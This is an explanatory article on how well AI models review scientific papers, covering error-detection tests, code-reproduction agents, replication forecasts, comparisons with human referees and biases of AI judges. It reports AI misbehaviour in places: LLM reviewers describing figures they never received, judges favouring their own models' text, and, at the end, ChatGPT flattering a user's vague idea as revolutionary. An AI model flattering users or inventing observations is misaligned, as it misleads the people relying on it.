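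In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California released a preprint in which 15 LLMs reviewed the same reports. None of the models had specific training in assessing medical papers. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the planted errors, against about 27% for the 607 human reviewers, GeekWeek reports. The weakest model found more than half. Average times per review ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

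The models might have seen the 2008 papers, or even the list of planted errors, in their training text. Rust's team therefore planted the same 14 kinds of error in 58 trials published in 2026, most of which appeared after the models' training had ended, and gave the models no internet access. The best score on these was 99%, so memory does not explain the result. (Press accounts differ slightly on this figure. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, gives 99% as Opus 5.5's score for serious errors without separating the old papers from the new.)

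The comparison with people is less fair than it looks, because nobody had told the human reviewers to list every flaw. A reviewer who has found one good reason to reject a paper may stop there, whereas an LLM keeps looking. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies peer review, made this objection when *Science* covered the preprint. But early stopping probably explains only part of the gap. In the 2008 experiment, the reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than the others, and fewer than 40% of them noticed that the trial had assigned patients to groups in a biased way, one of the most serious errors a randomised trial can have.

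The models also had eighteen more years of guidance on how to run and report a trial, some of which was not yet in common use in 2008. A fairer test would give today's reviewers and models the same new papers and the same instruction to list all the errors.

The scoring may also be biased. Two LLMs, Fable 5 and Opus 5, compared each review with a fixed answer key without knowing who wrote it. Both are Anthropic models, like the top scorer, and LLM judges can favour text that resembles their own. The answer key leaves less room for this than an open question about quality would. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol also scored 94% with the same judges, so favouritism might explain the order of the top two models but hardly the gap between them and the human reviewers.

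False alarms matter more for anyone who wants to act on the verdicts. The models reported flaws in 14–29% of control papers, which had no planted errors. Suppose this is the rate of false alarms for sound papers, and a tenth of a journal's submissions have a serious error. Even if a model catches 96% of the flawed papers, only 27–43% of the papers it flags will have a serious error. An editor who looks at each flagged paper would find the flags very useful, but a journal that automatically rejected flagged papers would turn away more sound papers than flawed ones.

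Some of the apparent false alarms may have been valid criticisms, because unaltered papers can have faults too. The models' most common criticism of unaltered papers from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, two of the most selective medical journals, was that the results did not fully support the conclusions. Whether such a criticism is right is partly a matter of judgement, so a fixed answer key can't settle it.

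Clinical trials also suit this kind of test unusually well because their methods follow strict conventions. A reviewer can check known requirements one at a time, such as how the researchers assigned patients to groups, whether an ethics committee approved the trial, and how many patients dropped out. The preprint is good evidence that current models do this better than a typical reviewer does, but weaker evidence about papers in fields without such a list.

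### Why other tests give lower figures

*Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026), published in the same month as Rust's preprint, reports much worse results. Hamroun took 200 articles from 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and planted one field-specific methodological or statistical flaw in each. Four current LLMs caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. The models were not generally lenient, since they recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of the published articles. They often objected to a paper but missed the planted flaw.

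The figures for FLAWS, a test built from machine-learning papers, are lower still, largely because of how its designers chose the errors. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the main claims of 623 papers and rewrite passages to undermine one claim at a time. Each error had to be conceptual and detectable by a reader from the text. The researchers dropped errors that the model rated as too easy, then dropped any that a fresh copy of the model that had planted them found in the altered paper. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's remained.

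Five models then searched the finished papers, and each could name up to ten suspicious passages per paper. GPT-5 did best. Its ten passages included the planted error 39.1% of the time, and its first three included it 19.2% of the time. Gemini did worst, at 19.8% with ten passages. But the planted errors were chosen because a strong model had failed to find them, so GPT-5 doesn't necessarily miss 61% of the errors in ordinary papers. Newer models have also replaced all five. The scoring was lenient in one way, though, because a model got credit for pointing to the right passage even if it couldn't explain the error.

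*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used no such filter. The team built an error checker on GPT-5 and tested it on five papers that members of the team had written. They made three altered copies of each paper and planted six mistakes in each copy, for a total of 90. Some mistakes, such as a wrong sum, took no expertise to spot, while others depended on advanced mathematics. The checker found an average of 60.0% of the mistakes over three runs, catching more of those in formulas (66.7%) than in prose (55.9%).

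| Papers | Planted errors | Systems tested | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | 14 standard kinds of error | 15 LLMs, 2026 | 53–99% |
| Articles in leading scientific and medical journals | One flaw per paper, specific to the field | 4 LLMs, 2026 | 17.0–60.5% |
| Machine-learning papers | Conceptual errors that the model planting them had failed to find | 5 LLMs, 2025 | 19.8–39.1% |
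| Machine-learning papers | Factual, numerical and mathematical mistakes, six per copy | GPT-5 checker, 2025 | 60.0% |

The instructions given to a model also affect its score. Xi and colleagues asked only for errors, while Hamroun asked for a full review. Xi and colleagues based their choice on an experiment by Liu and Shah (2023), who planted errors in 13 papers. GPT-4 struggled to find the errors when asked to review the papers, but did better when asked to look for errors. Human reviewers may have the same difficulty, because a review also covers novelty, clarity and importance. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a planted flaw. Hamroun's best model scored 60.5%, which is well below 96% but far above the rate for those human reviews.

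Systems that search for evidence can also have trouble noticing what a paper leaves out. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tests a checker on studies that estimate the effects of a climate policy without running an experiment. Such studies rest on assumptions, for example that emissions in two countries would have moved in parallel if neither had adopted the policy. The checker caught flawed defences of an assumption 86–91% of the time, but when the researchers deleted the defence altogether, it caught the gap only 45% of the time.

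In most of the cases it missed, the checker answered "unknown" instead of wrongly approving the study. The researchers designed it to abstain when it could not find the relevant passage, which partly explains the low figure. The test was also small, with 33 altered texts, and used an old model, GPT-4o. But omissions are common in real papers. For example, an author who tries twelve analyses and reports only the one that worked leaves out the most important fact in the study.

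*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that LLM reviewers failed to detect errors and described figures they had never received. Readers who see a confident remark about a graph will naturally assume that the reviewer looked at it. When the researchers supplied the figures, the models gave slightly higher scores and caught fewer errors.

With results this uneven, an editor can't assume that a model's published error-detection rate will hold for a journal's submissions. The journal would have to plant the kinds of errors its own authors make, measure how many the model finds, and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions changed.

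### Mistakes in papers that had already passed review

Researchers who plant errors in a paper know what the model should find, but planted errors may not resemble the ones scientists make. Zhang and Abernethy (2025) used real errors from papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv, and OpenAI's o3 did best of the models they tried. Authors often give a vague reason for withdrawing a paper, so it can be unclear what the model should have found. A withdrawn paper may also have other faults that nobody wrote down.

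Bianchi and colleagues didn't need an answer key because they had people check each mistake their AI checker reported. The checker looked only for mistakes with a right or wrong answer, such as miscalculations, invalid steps in a derivation and tables that contradict the text. One copy of GPT-5 listed possible mistakes and a second copy removed apparent false alarms. Members of the team then examined all 316 reported mistakes in 60 published papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. However, they were judging their own system, and the papers' authors might have contested some of the verdicts.

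They also ran the checker on 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. It reported at least one mistake in 2,481 of them, and an average of 4.66 per paper. If 83.2% of the reported mistakes were real and the checker found 60% of all the mistakes, the true average would be about 6.5. This estimate is rough because the mistakes the team planted may have been easier or harder to find than natural ones.

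If any confirmed mistake counted against a paper, almost the whole literature would fail. Most of the mistakes were minor, such as a wrong cross-reference or a typing error in a formula that was used correctly elsewhere. The human checkers thought that 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes might affect a paper's results or seriously mislead readers. The AI checker chose 76, including 62 of those 86, so it was fairly good at telling serious mistakes from trivial ones, but it left out 24 that people considered serious. Even a serious mistake doesn't necessarily make the finding false. One paper overstated the size of a public dataset a hundredfold, which would mislead anyone planning to use it, but the dataset's true size doesn't show whether the paper's method worked.

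The result that attracted most attention was a rise in the average number of reported mistakes per paper at NeurIPS, the conference that ran the two-committee experiments, from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices could have produced an increase, so the team repeated the count on the first ten pages of each paper, and the average still rose. The checker may not be equally reliable on old and new papers. The team measured its precision on a single sample of papers rather than year by year, and GPT-5 might raise more false alarms about recent methods that its training text hardly covered. Even so, a rise of 55% is large, and it would be expected if authors were writing faster and reviewers had less time.

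### Running the analysis again

A reader can't tell from a manuscript whether the described analysis produced the reported numbers, but someone with the data and code can run the analysis and compare the results. Researchers usually call this reproducing a result, while replicating it means collecting new data. Reproduction used to take a specialist days or weeks, because research code is often poorly documented and depends on old versions of other software, so hardly any reviewers tried it. AI agents, which are LLMs that can run programs and act on the output, have greatly reduced the work involved.

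SAI Labs used AI agents to check 168 papers that the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had selected for talks. The agents extracted each paper's main claims, downloaded the supporting materials, reran experiments where they could and compared the results with the published ones. According to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, 92 of the papers had at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34 of those 92 papers, and more than 80% of the claims in only eight.

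The other 84 papers may still be sound. An agent can fail to reproduce a result because the authors did not release their data, the experiment needs more computing power than the agent has, or the agent set something up incorrectly. A failed reproduction, like a failed Lean check, therefore does little by itself to settle whether a claim is true. To tell a false claim from a failed attempt, somebody has to read the agent's records or ask the authors. The authors could often resolve the question in an afternoon, and a journal could require them to do so before it accepts the paper.

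A successful rerun is more informative, but it only confirms that the code and data produce the reported numbers. If the authors tested their method on data that had leaked into its training set, the rerun will reproduce the inflated score. FactReview, a system that runs a paper's code as part of the review, has the same limitation. Running the code is still a real advance over only reading the paper, because persuasive writing can't change the output. It works best in machine learning, where the experiment itself is a computation. In biology or medicine, an agent can rerun the statistics but not the experiment, and many authors can't share patient records.

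### Comparing a claim with everything else in print

Reviewers can also check a claim against what other people have measured. A human expert does this from memory and a search of the literature, whereas an AI system can do it for every number in a paper. Bianchi and colleagues' checker caught the overstated dataset size this way. The paper it was checking gave the size as 30 million pairs, and the checker flagged that the dataset has about 0.3 million. It had no search tool, so it must have learned the right figure in training.

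AI can also find errors in the reference works that people would use for such a check. Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, was using an AI model to predict the boiling points of molecules, and its predictions kept differing from the values in a standard reference database that dates back more than 75 years. According to Qazinform, Pios first assumed that the model was wrong, but when he checked the original literature, he found that the errors were in the database. The model also led him to a typing error in an older paper, and to inaccurate measurements that modern reference works had copied from century-old studies. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) describes AI as good at finding faults in old papers and databases.

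The model could be right where the reference work was wrong because boiling points follow patterns. A molecule's boiling point depends on its size, its shape and how strongly it attracts its neighbours, so a model trained on thousands of molecules can detect a value that doesn't fit. But a correct value may also not fit, because the molecule is unusual. Water boils more than 150 °C above what one would guess from the similar compound hydrogen sulphide, and a model trained without examples of such strong attractions might flag the correct value as an error. Pios used the disagreement to decide where to look, then found out which value was right from the original papers.

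The case also shows why agreement between sources can mislead an AI judge. Ten handbooks that give the same boiling point provide only one piece of evidence if they all copied it from the same old experiment. The training data of an LLM trained on those handbooks would contain the wrong value ten times and perhaps never the correction. To weigh a claim properly against the literature, the LLM would have to trace each value back to the original measurement. Pios did this by hand, and an agent with access to the old papers could probably do much of it.

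### Predicting whether a result will hold

Replication is the most direct test of an empirical claim, but it costs about as much as the original study. If a model could predict which findings would replicate, people could spend the money on replicating the doubtful ones. The need became clear in 2015, when about 60% of a set of experiments from leading psychology journals failed to replicate, according to a Kellogg Insight article on work by Yang Yang, Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi.

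Yang and colleagues trained a model on the text of studies that others had already tried to replicate, then tested it on studies it had not seen. They reported in 2020 that it predicted replication about as well as prediction markets, in which researchers bet on which findings will hold up. A paper's wording was a better predictor than its reported statistics. The model relied only on combinations of words that tended to accompany success or failure, without understanding the experiments.

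A program that always predicted failure would have been right about 60% of the time in the 2015 psychology replications. Prediction markets do better but are still wrong about many findings. A model as accurate as the markets can help a funder choose which findings to test first. But a scientist whose finding it gave a low chance of replicating would have good reason to ask for a replication instead of accepting the forecast.

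Later researchers asked LLMs to predict the results themselves. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues (2024) took abstracts from recent neuroscience papers and made a second version of each with a different outcome, such as activity in a brain region falling instead of rising. LLMs and human experts then had to pick the original. The LLMs were right 81% of the time and the experts 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers counted whichever version a model assigned a higher probability as its choice, so the models gave no explanations.

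In the social sciences, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 predict the effects measured in 70 survey experiments on large samples of Americans. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, where 1 is perfect agreement, and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The correlation was just as high for studies that were unpublished when the model's training ended, so memorized results do not explain its accuracy. Today's models are far stronger than those in either study and may forecast better.

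These results suggest that LLMs have learned a lot about how experiments tend to turn out, perhaps more than a single expert can. But the two studies measure how well LLMs predict what researchers reported, and a reported result can be false. A model trained on a literature biased toward positive findings will learn to expect them. Forecasts are also least useful for surprising results, where a verdict would matter most, because a surprising result gets a low probability whether it is a mistake or a discovery.

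DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, is funding a programme called Scientific Feasibility (SciFy) to develop automated ways of judging whether a scientific claim is feasible. If someone claims to have built a battery that holds more energy than its chemicals could release, a system with the relevant chemical data can reject the claim without making a forecast, and can show the calculation. Feasibility is a promising thing for AI to judge because other people can check the reasons. But a claim to have built a feasible battery may still be false, so passing the test would establish very little.

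### Data that somebody made up

Suppose two laboratories submit identical manuscripts, but one of them made up its results instead of running the experiment. A judge who sees only the text has to give both manuscripts the same verdict, and so will be wrong about at least one of them. A stronger model doesn't help, because the text contains no evidence of which laboratory ran the experiment.

Human reviewers have the same limitation. *Peer Review* gives the example of two fraudulent stem-cell papers by the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk, which passed review at *Science*. The fraud came out after a former member of his laboratory tipped off a television programme and readers on a Korean web forum noticed duplicated photographs. His university then had the cells' DNA tested and found that the stem-cell lines he described did not exist. AI could have spotted the duplicated photographs,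 but the tip and the DNA tests required access to the laboratory.

Carelessly invented results leave inconsistencies in a manuscript. Suppose a paper reports that 20 people rated their pain in whole numbers and that the average was 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 0.05, such as 3.45 or 3.50. The author may have invented the figure, mistyped it, or left out somebody who dropped out. An AI reviewer could apply such tests to every paper a journal receives and ask for an explanation without accusing anybody.

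Access to a study's underlying data makes problems much easier to detect. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to the journal between 2017 and 2020. He judged that 2% of the trials for which he had only the manuscript contained false data. For trials where he also had a spreadsheet of each patient's measurements, the figure was 44%, because he could see such things as blocks of numbers copied from one group of patients to another. The two sets of trials are not strictly comparable, because he requested some of the spreadsheets after becoming suspicious. But the gap is so wide that many of the trials he saw only as manuscripts probably had problems he could not detect.

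If journals required the spreadsheets, an AI reviewer could look for the same signs in every submission. It would catch authors who copy and paste data, but not those who simulate patients with a program. A few lines of code can draw 400 blood pressures from a realistic distribution and lower half of them by the desired amount. The reported averages would all match the data, and an agent that reran the analysis would reproduce the published result exactly. To catch the fraud, someone would have to ask the hospital whether the patients exist, or run the trial again.

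## Do AI reviewers judge papers as well as experts do?

Besides finding errors, a reviewer has to decide which faults matter, what the authors should do about them, and whether the paper meets the standards of its field. Two large studies in 2026 compared whole AI reviews with reviews by experts, and in both the best AI reviews scored higher overall than good human ones. This is strong evidence that AI can give authors useful criticism, but neither study tested whether AI can tell which papers are sound.

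### Grading 2,960 criticisms

Kim and colleagues collected 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly from *Nature Communications*. The journals had published the human reviewers' reports, and the authors had posted their pre-review manuscripts. The researchers gave these manuscripts to AI reviewers built on three leading models of late 2025: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers could open supplementary files, run code and search the web, but they couldn't access the publisher's site, where they might have found the human reports.

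Most earlier studies compared final scores or accept-or-reject recommendations. Kim and colleagues instead split every review into single criticisms, 2,960 in all, and 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading them on papers from their own subfields. The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct, meaning that it was clearly stated and the paper really had the problem. They then graded correct criticisms for significance from 0 to 2, with 1 for minor matters such as typing errors. If the grade was above 0, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Finally, they chose the best and worst of each paper's human reviewers to compare with the AI reviewers.

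| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

All three AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. GPT-5.2 still scored higher than that human in the last column because more of its correct points were important. The other two models also scored higher, but by margins small enough to be due to chance.

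GPT-5.2's lead came mostly from its scores for significance, which is also what the experts agreed on least. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist graded the same criticisms, and the two agreed on correctness 86% of the time but on significance only 60%. The AI reviewers could make no more than five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers averaged about nine. Kim and colleagues regard this limit as a handicap for the AI, and it does reduce how much a review can cover. But it probably also raises the average significance of the AI's criticisms, because a reviewer who can make only five will probably leave out typing errors.

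The scientists also compared whole reviews. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human's in 48.6% of comparisons, and the other two models' reviews at least as good in just under a third. On that measure, the best human reviewer was still slightly ahead of the best AI. But an editor can't know in advance which referee will be the best, and all three AI reviewers clearly beat the lowest-rated human.

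### What the scientists complained about

The scientists' written comments included 260 complaints about the AI reviews, which Kim and colleagues sorted into 16 recurring weaknesses. Five of these account for almost three-quarters of the complaints.

The most common complaint (54 comments) was that the AI reviewers were ignorant of a field's customs. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper from CERN did not document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because CERN's teams keep such material internal and nobody expects them to publish it with each paper. The next most common complaint (46 comments) was that the AI reviewers were too harsh or asked for work beyond the scope of the paper.

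In 37 comments, the scientists pointed out that the AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, but the paper included an equation and several lines of text on that correction. Kim and colleagues think this happens because an AI reviewer that has read more files than it can hold at once replaces some with summaries, which lose details. The scientists also often complained that the three AI reviewers repeated each other (28 comments) and that their reviews were vague or wordy and did not end in a clear request (24). In nine comments, they objected that an AI reviewer had cited evidence published after the manuscript, which the authors could not have known about.

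The scientists praised the AI reviewers most for checking statistics and reading the authors' code. For one quantum physics paper, GPT-5.2 compared the formula in the text with the code and found that readers could not tell which of two versions the authors had used. No other reviewer had checked this. The expert was impressed and admitted to not regularly comparing formulas with code because it takes so long.

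When an AI reviewer falsely claims that something is missing, the author can answer by giving the line number. Disputes about a field's customs are harder to settle because the custom may be wrong. Psychologists used to accept very small samples as normal, and many of the resulting findings later failed to replicate, so an AI reviewer that demanded larger samples would have been right. The demand made of the CERN paper is also reasonable by general standards of open science. But a journal that rejected every paper that fell short of such standards would turn away many whose conclusions are correct.

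### Three AI reviewers are less than three opinions

Kim and colleagues also checked how often different reviewers made the same point. Two criticisms matched if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper, so asking for error bars on a graph did not match asking for clearer colours on it. Because there were 65,704 pairs of criticisms to compare, the researchers used GPT-5.4, after finding that it agreed with human judgement on 93% of a sample of 164 pairs.

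Of the AI reviewers' criticisms, 26% matched nothing any human reviewer had written. The scientists judged about 82% of these correct, nearly the same share as for the other AI criticisms, but less often rated them highly significant. An AI reviewer can therefore add correct criticisms that a human panel misses.

The AI reviewers resembled each other much more than the human reviewers did. When the researchers paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each criticism from another, about 21% of the pairs matched, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. These percentages depend on the length of the reviews. Even if two reviewers made the same four criticisms, only four of the sixteen possible pairs, or 25%, would match. The AI reviews had about four criticisms each, so 21% means they had a lot in common. The human reviews were longer, which lowers their percentage, so the sevenfold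 gap exaggerates the difference.

The three models raised some different criticisms, though. Together they covered 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, compared with 27% for one model alone. For 83% of the human criticisms, at least one model commented on the same part of the paper, but often with a different complaint.

Agreement between AI reviewers should therefore count for less than agreement between people. An editor has good reason to believe three human referees who independently call a method unsound, but three models that agree may all have made the same mistake, even if they come from different companies. An author who wants to appeal one model's verdict would do better to ask a person than another model.

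### Claude against well-paid experts

Beating unpaid referees who are short of time might not mean much, so *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with those from rapidPeer, a service run by King's institute at Harvard. The service pays outside experts well to review faculty members' drafts before submission to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

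The study covers 124 papers with 134 human reviews, written between 2019 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than any of Kim and colleagues' three main reviewers, reviewed each paper twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no web access, and once with instructions written for an AI and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared each AI review with the human one. To keep their order from affecting the result, a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it in both positions.

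*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports on a study that paired AI reviews with human ones. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten pairs chosen at random, without knowing that one review in each came from an AI, and preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (87%). The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human reviewers' rate. King told Times Higher Education that he had expected the study to justify human reviewing, and the result was awkward for his own service, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation.

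Their result on incorrect claims seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that the AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human. A newer model may account for some of the difference. The human benchmarks also differ, because Kim and colleagues used the best of up to three reviewers, whom scientists picked after reading all the reports. The AI reviewers in that study also had to handle large collections of data and code, where they tended to lose track of things.

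One objection to the main comparison is that GPT-5.5 saw the two reviews but not the paper. Without the paper, a judge can tell which review is more detailed and better organised, but usually can't tell whether the criticisms are true. King and Worthington tested this by repeating the comparison with the manuscript included. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the AI judge still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs and never preferred the human review in both orders of presentation.

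They also tested whether style or length explained the result. In one check, they had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and in another, they compared only reviews of similar length. The AI reviews kept their lead in both, so it is unlikely that GPT-5.5 was only rewarding polished prose.

The scoring may still have favoured thoroughness over judgement. Besides ranking the reviews overall, GPT-5.5 compared them in up to seven areas, including methods, framing, communication, and figures and tables. An expert who spends two pages on the one assumption that ruins the paper would do badly in most of those areas, while an AI reviewer can comment on all of them. The editors' judgements are better evidence on this point, but all 30 concern the same ten pairs, which is little evidence for the word "dominate" in the title.

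King and Worthington say they did not measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers, or what would happen to science as a whole if journals switched to AI reviews. The first omission matters even if AI reviews serve only as advice, because authors and editors may like a long list of sensible suggestions that makes little difference to the final paper.

Two smaller studies from 2026, which King and Worthington summarise, had conflicting results. Rajakumar and colleagues compared reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, and found that the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors of a cardiology journal rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which were AI-written. The editors rated Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human reviewers on five of seven criteria. King and Worthington name the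 products but not the versions, and a difference of a year or two between versions could explain the conflict. The choice of measure could also explain it, since Rajakumar and colleagues compared the points that reviewers raised and Zancanaro and colleagues used editors' ratings.

### When one AI grades another

King and Worthington used a judge from a different company because models may favour their own writing. They cite experiments in which Laurito and colleagues (2025) had LLMs choose between items, such as products and scientific papers, based on descriptions written by either people or LLMs. The LLMs tended to prefer the items that LLMs had described, and did so more strongly than human judges. So the judge, GPT-5.5, may still favour Claude's prose.

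In the essay *Publish or Perish*, an academic named Maynard describes having Anthropic's Fable 5 write a paper that extended his own research, then editing it line by line because he found it tiresome to read. When he asked Fable and several other AI systems to compare the two versions, nearly all of them rated his much worse. This is one case, and his edits may have made the paper worse. But if AI judges generally share this preference, researchers who write their own papers will be at a disadvantage.

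King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews, which deals with a preference for AI style but not with a preference for the points an AI would make. Kim and colleagues' overlap figures suggest this second preference could be important. If GPT-5.5 would have criticised much the same things as Claude, it may rate Claude's review as more perceptive for that reason. Giving GPT-5.5 the manuscript doesn't remove the problem, since it would read the manuscript much as Claude did.

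Kim and colleagues' own work shows that an AI judge's grades can differ widely from those of experts. To avoid another 469 hours of grading for each new model, they built a benchmark in which an AI judge grades the criticisms instead of scientists. The AI judge agreed with the scientists on individual criticisms about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. Yet on the benchmark it rated 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, while the scientists had put the figure at 60.0%. The benchmark leaves out four of the 82 papers, too few to explain the gap.

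An AI judge can agree with experts fairly often and still be far off on the total if nearly all its mistakes go in the same direction. Kim and colleagues report that the AI judge is too lenient toward technically detailed criticisms, and AI reviewers write a lot of those. The 95.5% they report for their own reviewing service comes from the same benchmark, so it is probably too high as well. AI grades may still be useful for ranking models against each other, but measuring how often a reviewer is right requires experts to check a sample.

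### Useful criticism and right verdicts

Suppose a drug trial left out the patients who died during treatment. One reviewer lists twelve real shortcomings, such as unclear graphs and missing details about the dose, and recommends minor revisions. Another writes one sentence about the missing patients and recommends rejection. The first review would help improve most of the manuscript and might well win a comparison across seven areas, but only the second reviewer reached the right verdict.

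Both large studies measured usefulness. All 82 papers in Kim and colleagues' study had been accepted by *Nature* or one of its sister journals, so the study couldn't show how often an AI reviewer would pass a paper that experts had found unsound. RapidPeer tells its reviewers to help the author, and not to focus on whether the paper meets a particular standard. Turner points out that King and Worthington's results don't address the other job of peer review, which is to help an editor decide what to publish. He would have an accountable person decide whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal.

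A harsh review can help an author whether or not its verdict is right. Turner recounts that Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, gave Claude a paper he had already submitted to a leading journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies. Bloom wished he had asked it before submitting, so he evidently found the criticism useful, but that doesn't show whether the paper deserved rejection.

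An AI system could also misjudge a paper by relying on signs that are easy to check. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, accepts that automated checks can help reviewers, but objects to treating them as enough to identify bad science. She distinguishes checks on a paper's integrity, such as whether its references exist and its stated results can be reproduced, from judgements about whether its claims are credible. Invented references are a serious problem in any paper. But a study can measure the wrong thing even if its plan was registered in advance, and an exploratory study without a registered plan may be right.

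Researchers could test AI verdicts directly by asking models to judge the original manuscripts of papers whose findings other groups later replicated or showed to be wrong. They would have to choose papers whose findings were confirmed or refuted only after the models' training ended. Most existing studies of verdicts use an easier standard and compare the model's verdicts with those of journals or human raters.

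### Agreement with journals

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026) tested five open models (Llama 3.3, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and a version of Qwen trained on output from DeepSeek R1). The models had to predict whether each of 200 papers on organ transplants had appeared in a journal from the top, second, third or bottom quarter of the rankings. The best result was 35% correct, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best method put 78% of papers within one quarter of the right answer, but always answering "second quarter" would get 75%.

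This result is weak evidence about current AI reviewers. The models were small or old by 2026 standards, and most of the methods tested gave them only the abstract. The task was also to guess prestige, so a model that judged every paper's soundness perfectly might still do badly, because journals in the bottom quarter publish plenty of sound papers.

Stronger models agree with people better. *Just Ask the Model* compares GPT-5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, with human experts on 60 working papers in economics and other social sciences. GPT-5 Pro's ranking of the papers by overall quality agreed with a human expert's at least as well as two experts agreed with each other. This is a low standard, because experts often disagree, as the NeurIPS experiments showed for reviewers of machine-learning papers. The human ratings came from The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research and publishes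 the results, so the model might have seen some of the evaluations in training. An earlier report from the same project, *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025), describes a plan to deal with this by using papers whose evaluations were not yet public.

The largest set of AI verdicts comes from QED Science, a company founded by the molecular biologist Oded Rechavi of Tel Aviv University. According to The Scientist, the company's system scored 57,455 preprints posted between May 2025 and April 2026 on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. The system had no access to the authors' names or affiliations. It gave each paper a single score combining originality and validity, and the company used the scores to pick the top 1%. Rechavi says the scores should complement peer review, and hopes hiring and grant committees will use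 them to consider work not yet published in a journal.

The company tested the scores on nearly 5,000 preprints, of which almost 3,000 had later appeared in journals. Preprints with higher scores tended to appear in higher-ranked journals. The company then paired high-scoring preprints from low-ranking journals with low-scoring preprints from high-ranking journals. Experts who did not know where the preprints had been published preferred the one with the higher score 75% of the time.

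These results come from the company's white paper about its own product, and at least one of the scientists quoted in its favour had helped to refine the system. The paired test may also be unfair to the journals. QED scored the preprints and the experts read them, but the journals published the papers after review. If a weak preprint became a strong paper because its reviewers insisted on new experiments, the test would count the journal's decision as a mistake.

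Even a perfect match with journal rank would not show that the scores identify correct work. Editors of high-ranking journals look for surprising and important results, and the experts in the paired test chose the preprint of higher quality, which can mean many things. The score also combines originality and validity, so an exciting paper with a serious flaw could get the same score as a dull one without any. Pedro Beltrao, a biologist at ETH Zürich unconnected with the company, told *The Scientist* that the method probably measures one dimension of a paper's value. He still thinks scientists need such shortcuts because they can't read everything. But Hwang's two fraudulent stem-cell papers appeared in *Science*, one of the highest-ranked journals, so a score that followed journal rank perfectly would have put them near the top.

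## Can AI tell a crank theory from a real discovery?

Most of the papers in those studies came from working scientists, and many had already passed review at a leading journal. Amateurs who believe they have overturned a branch of physics write a different kind of paper. They also tend to show it to an ordinary chatbot in the middle of a long conversation, without asking it to act as a referee. Many have come away convinced that the chatbot had confirmed their discovery.

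### Three weeks with ChatGPT

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain π after his son showed him a video about its digits. In their New York Times article *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens*, Hill and Freedman (2025) reconstructed what followed from a transcript of more than 3,000 pages. Brooks, who had not finished high school, remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful" and was soon describing his vague idea about numbers and time as revolutionary.

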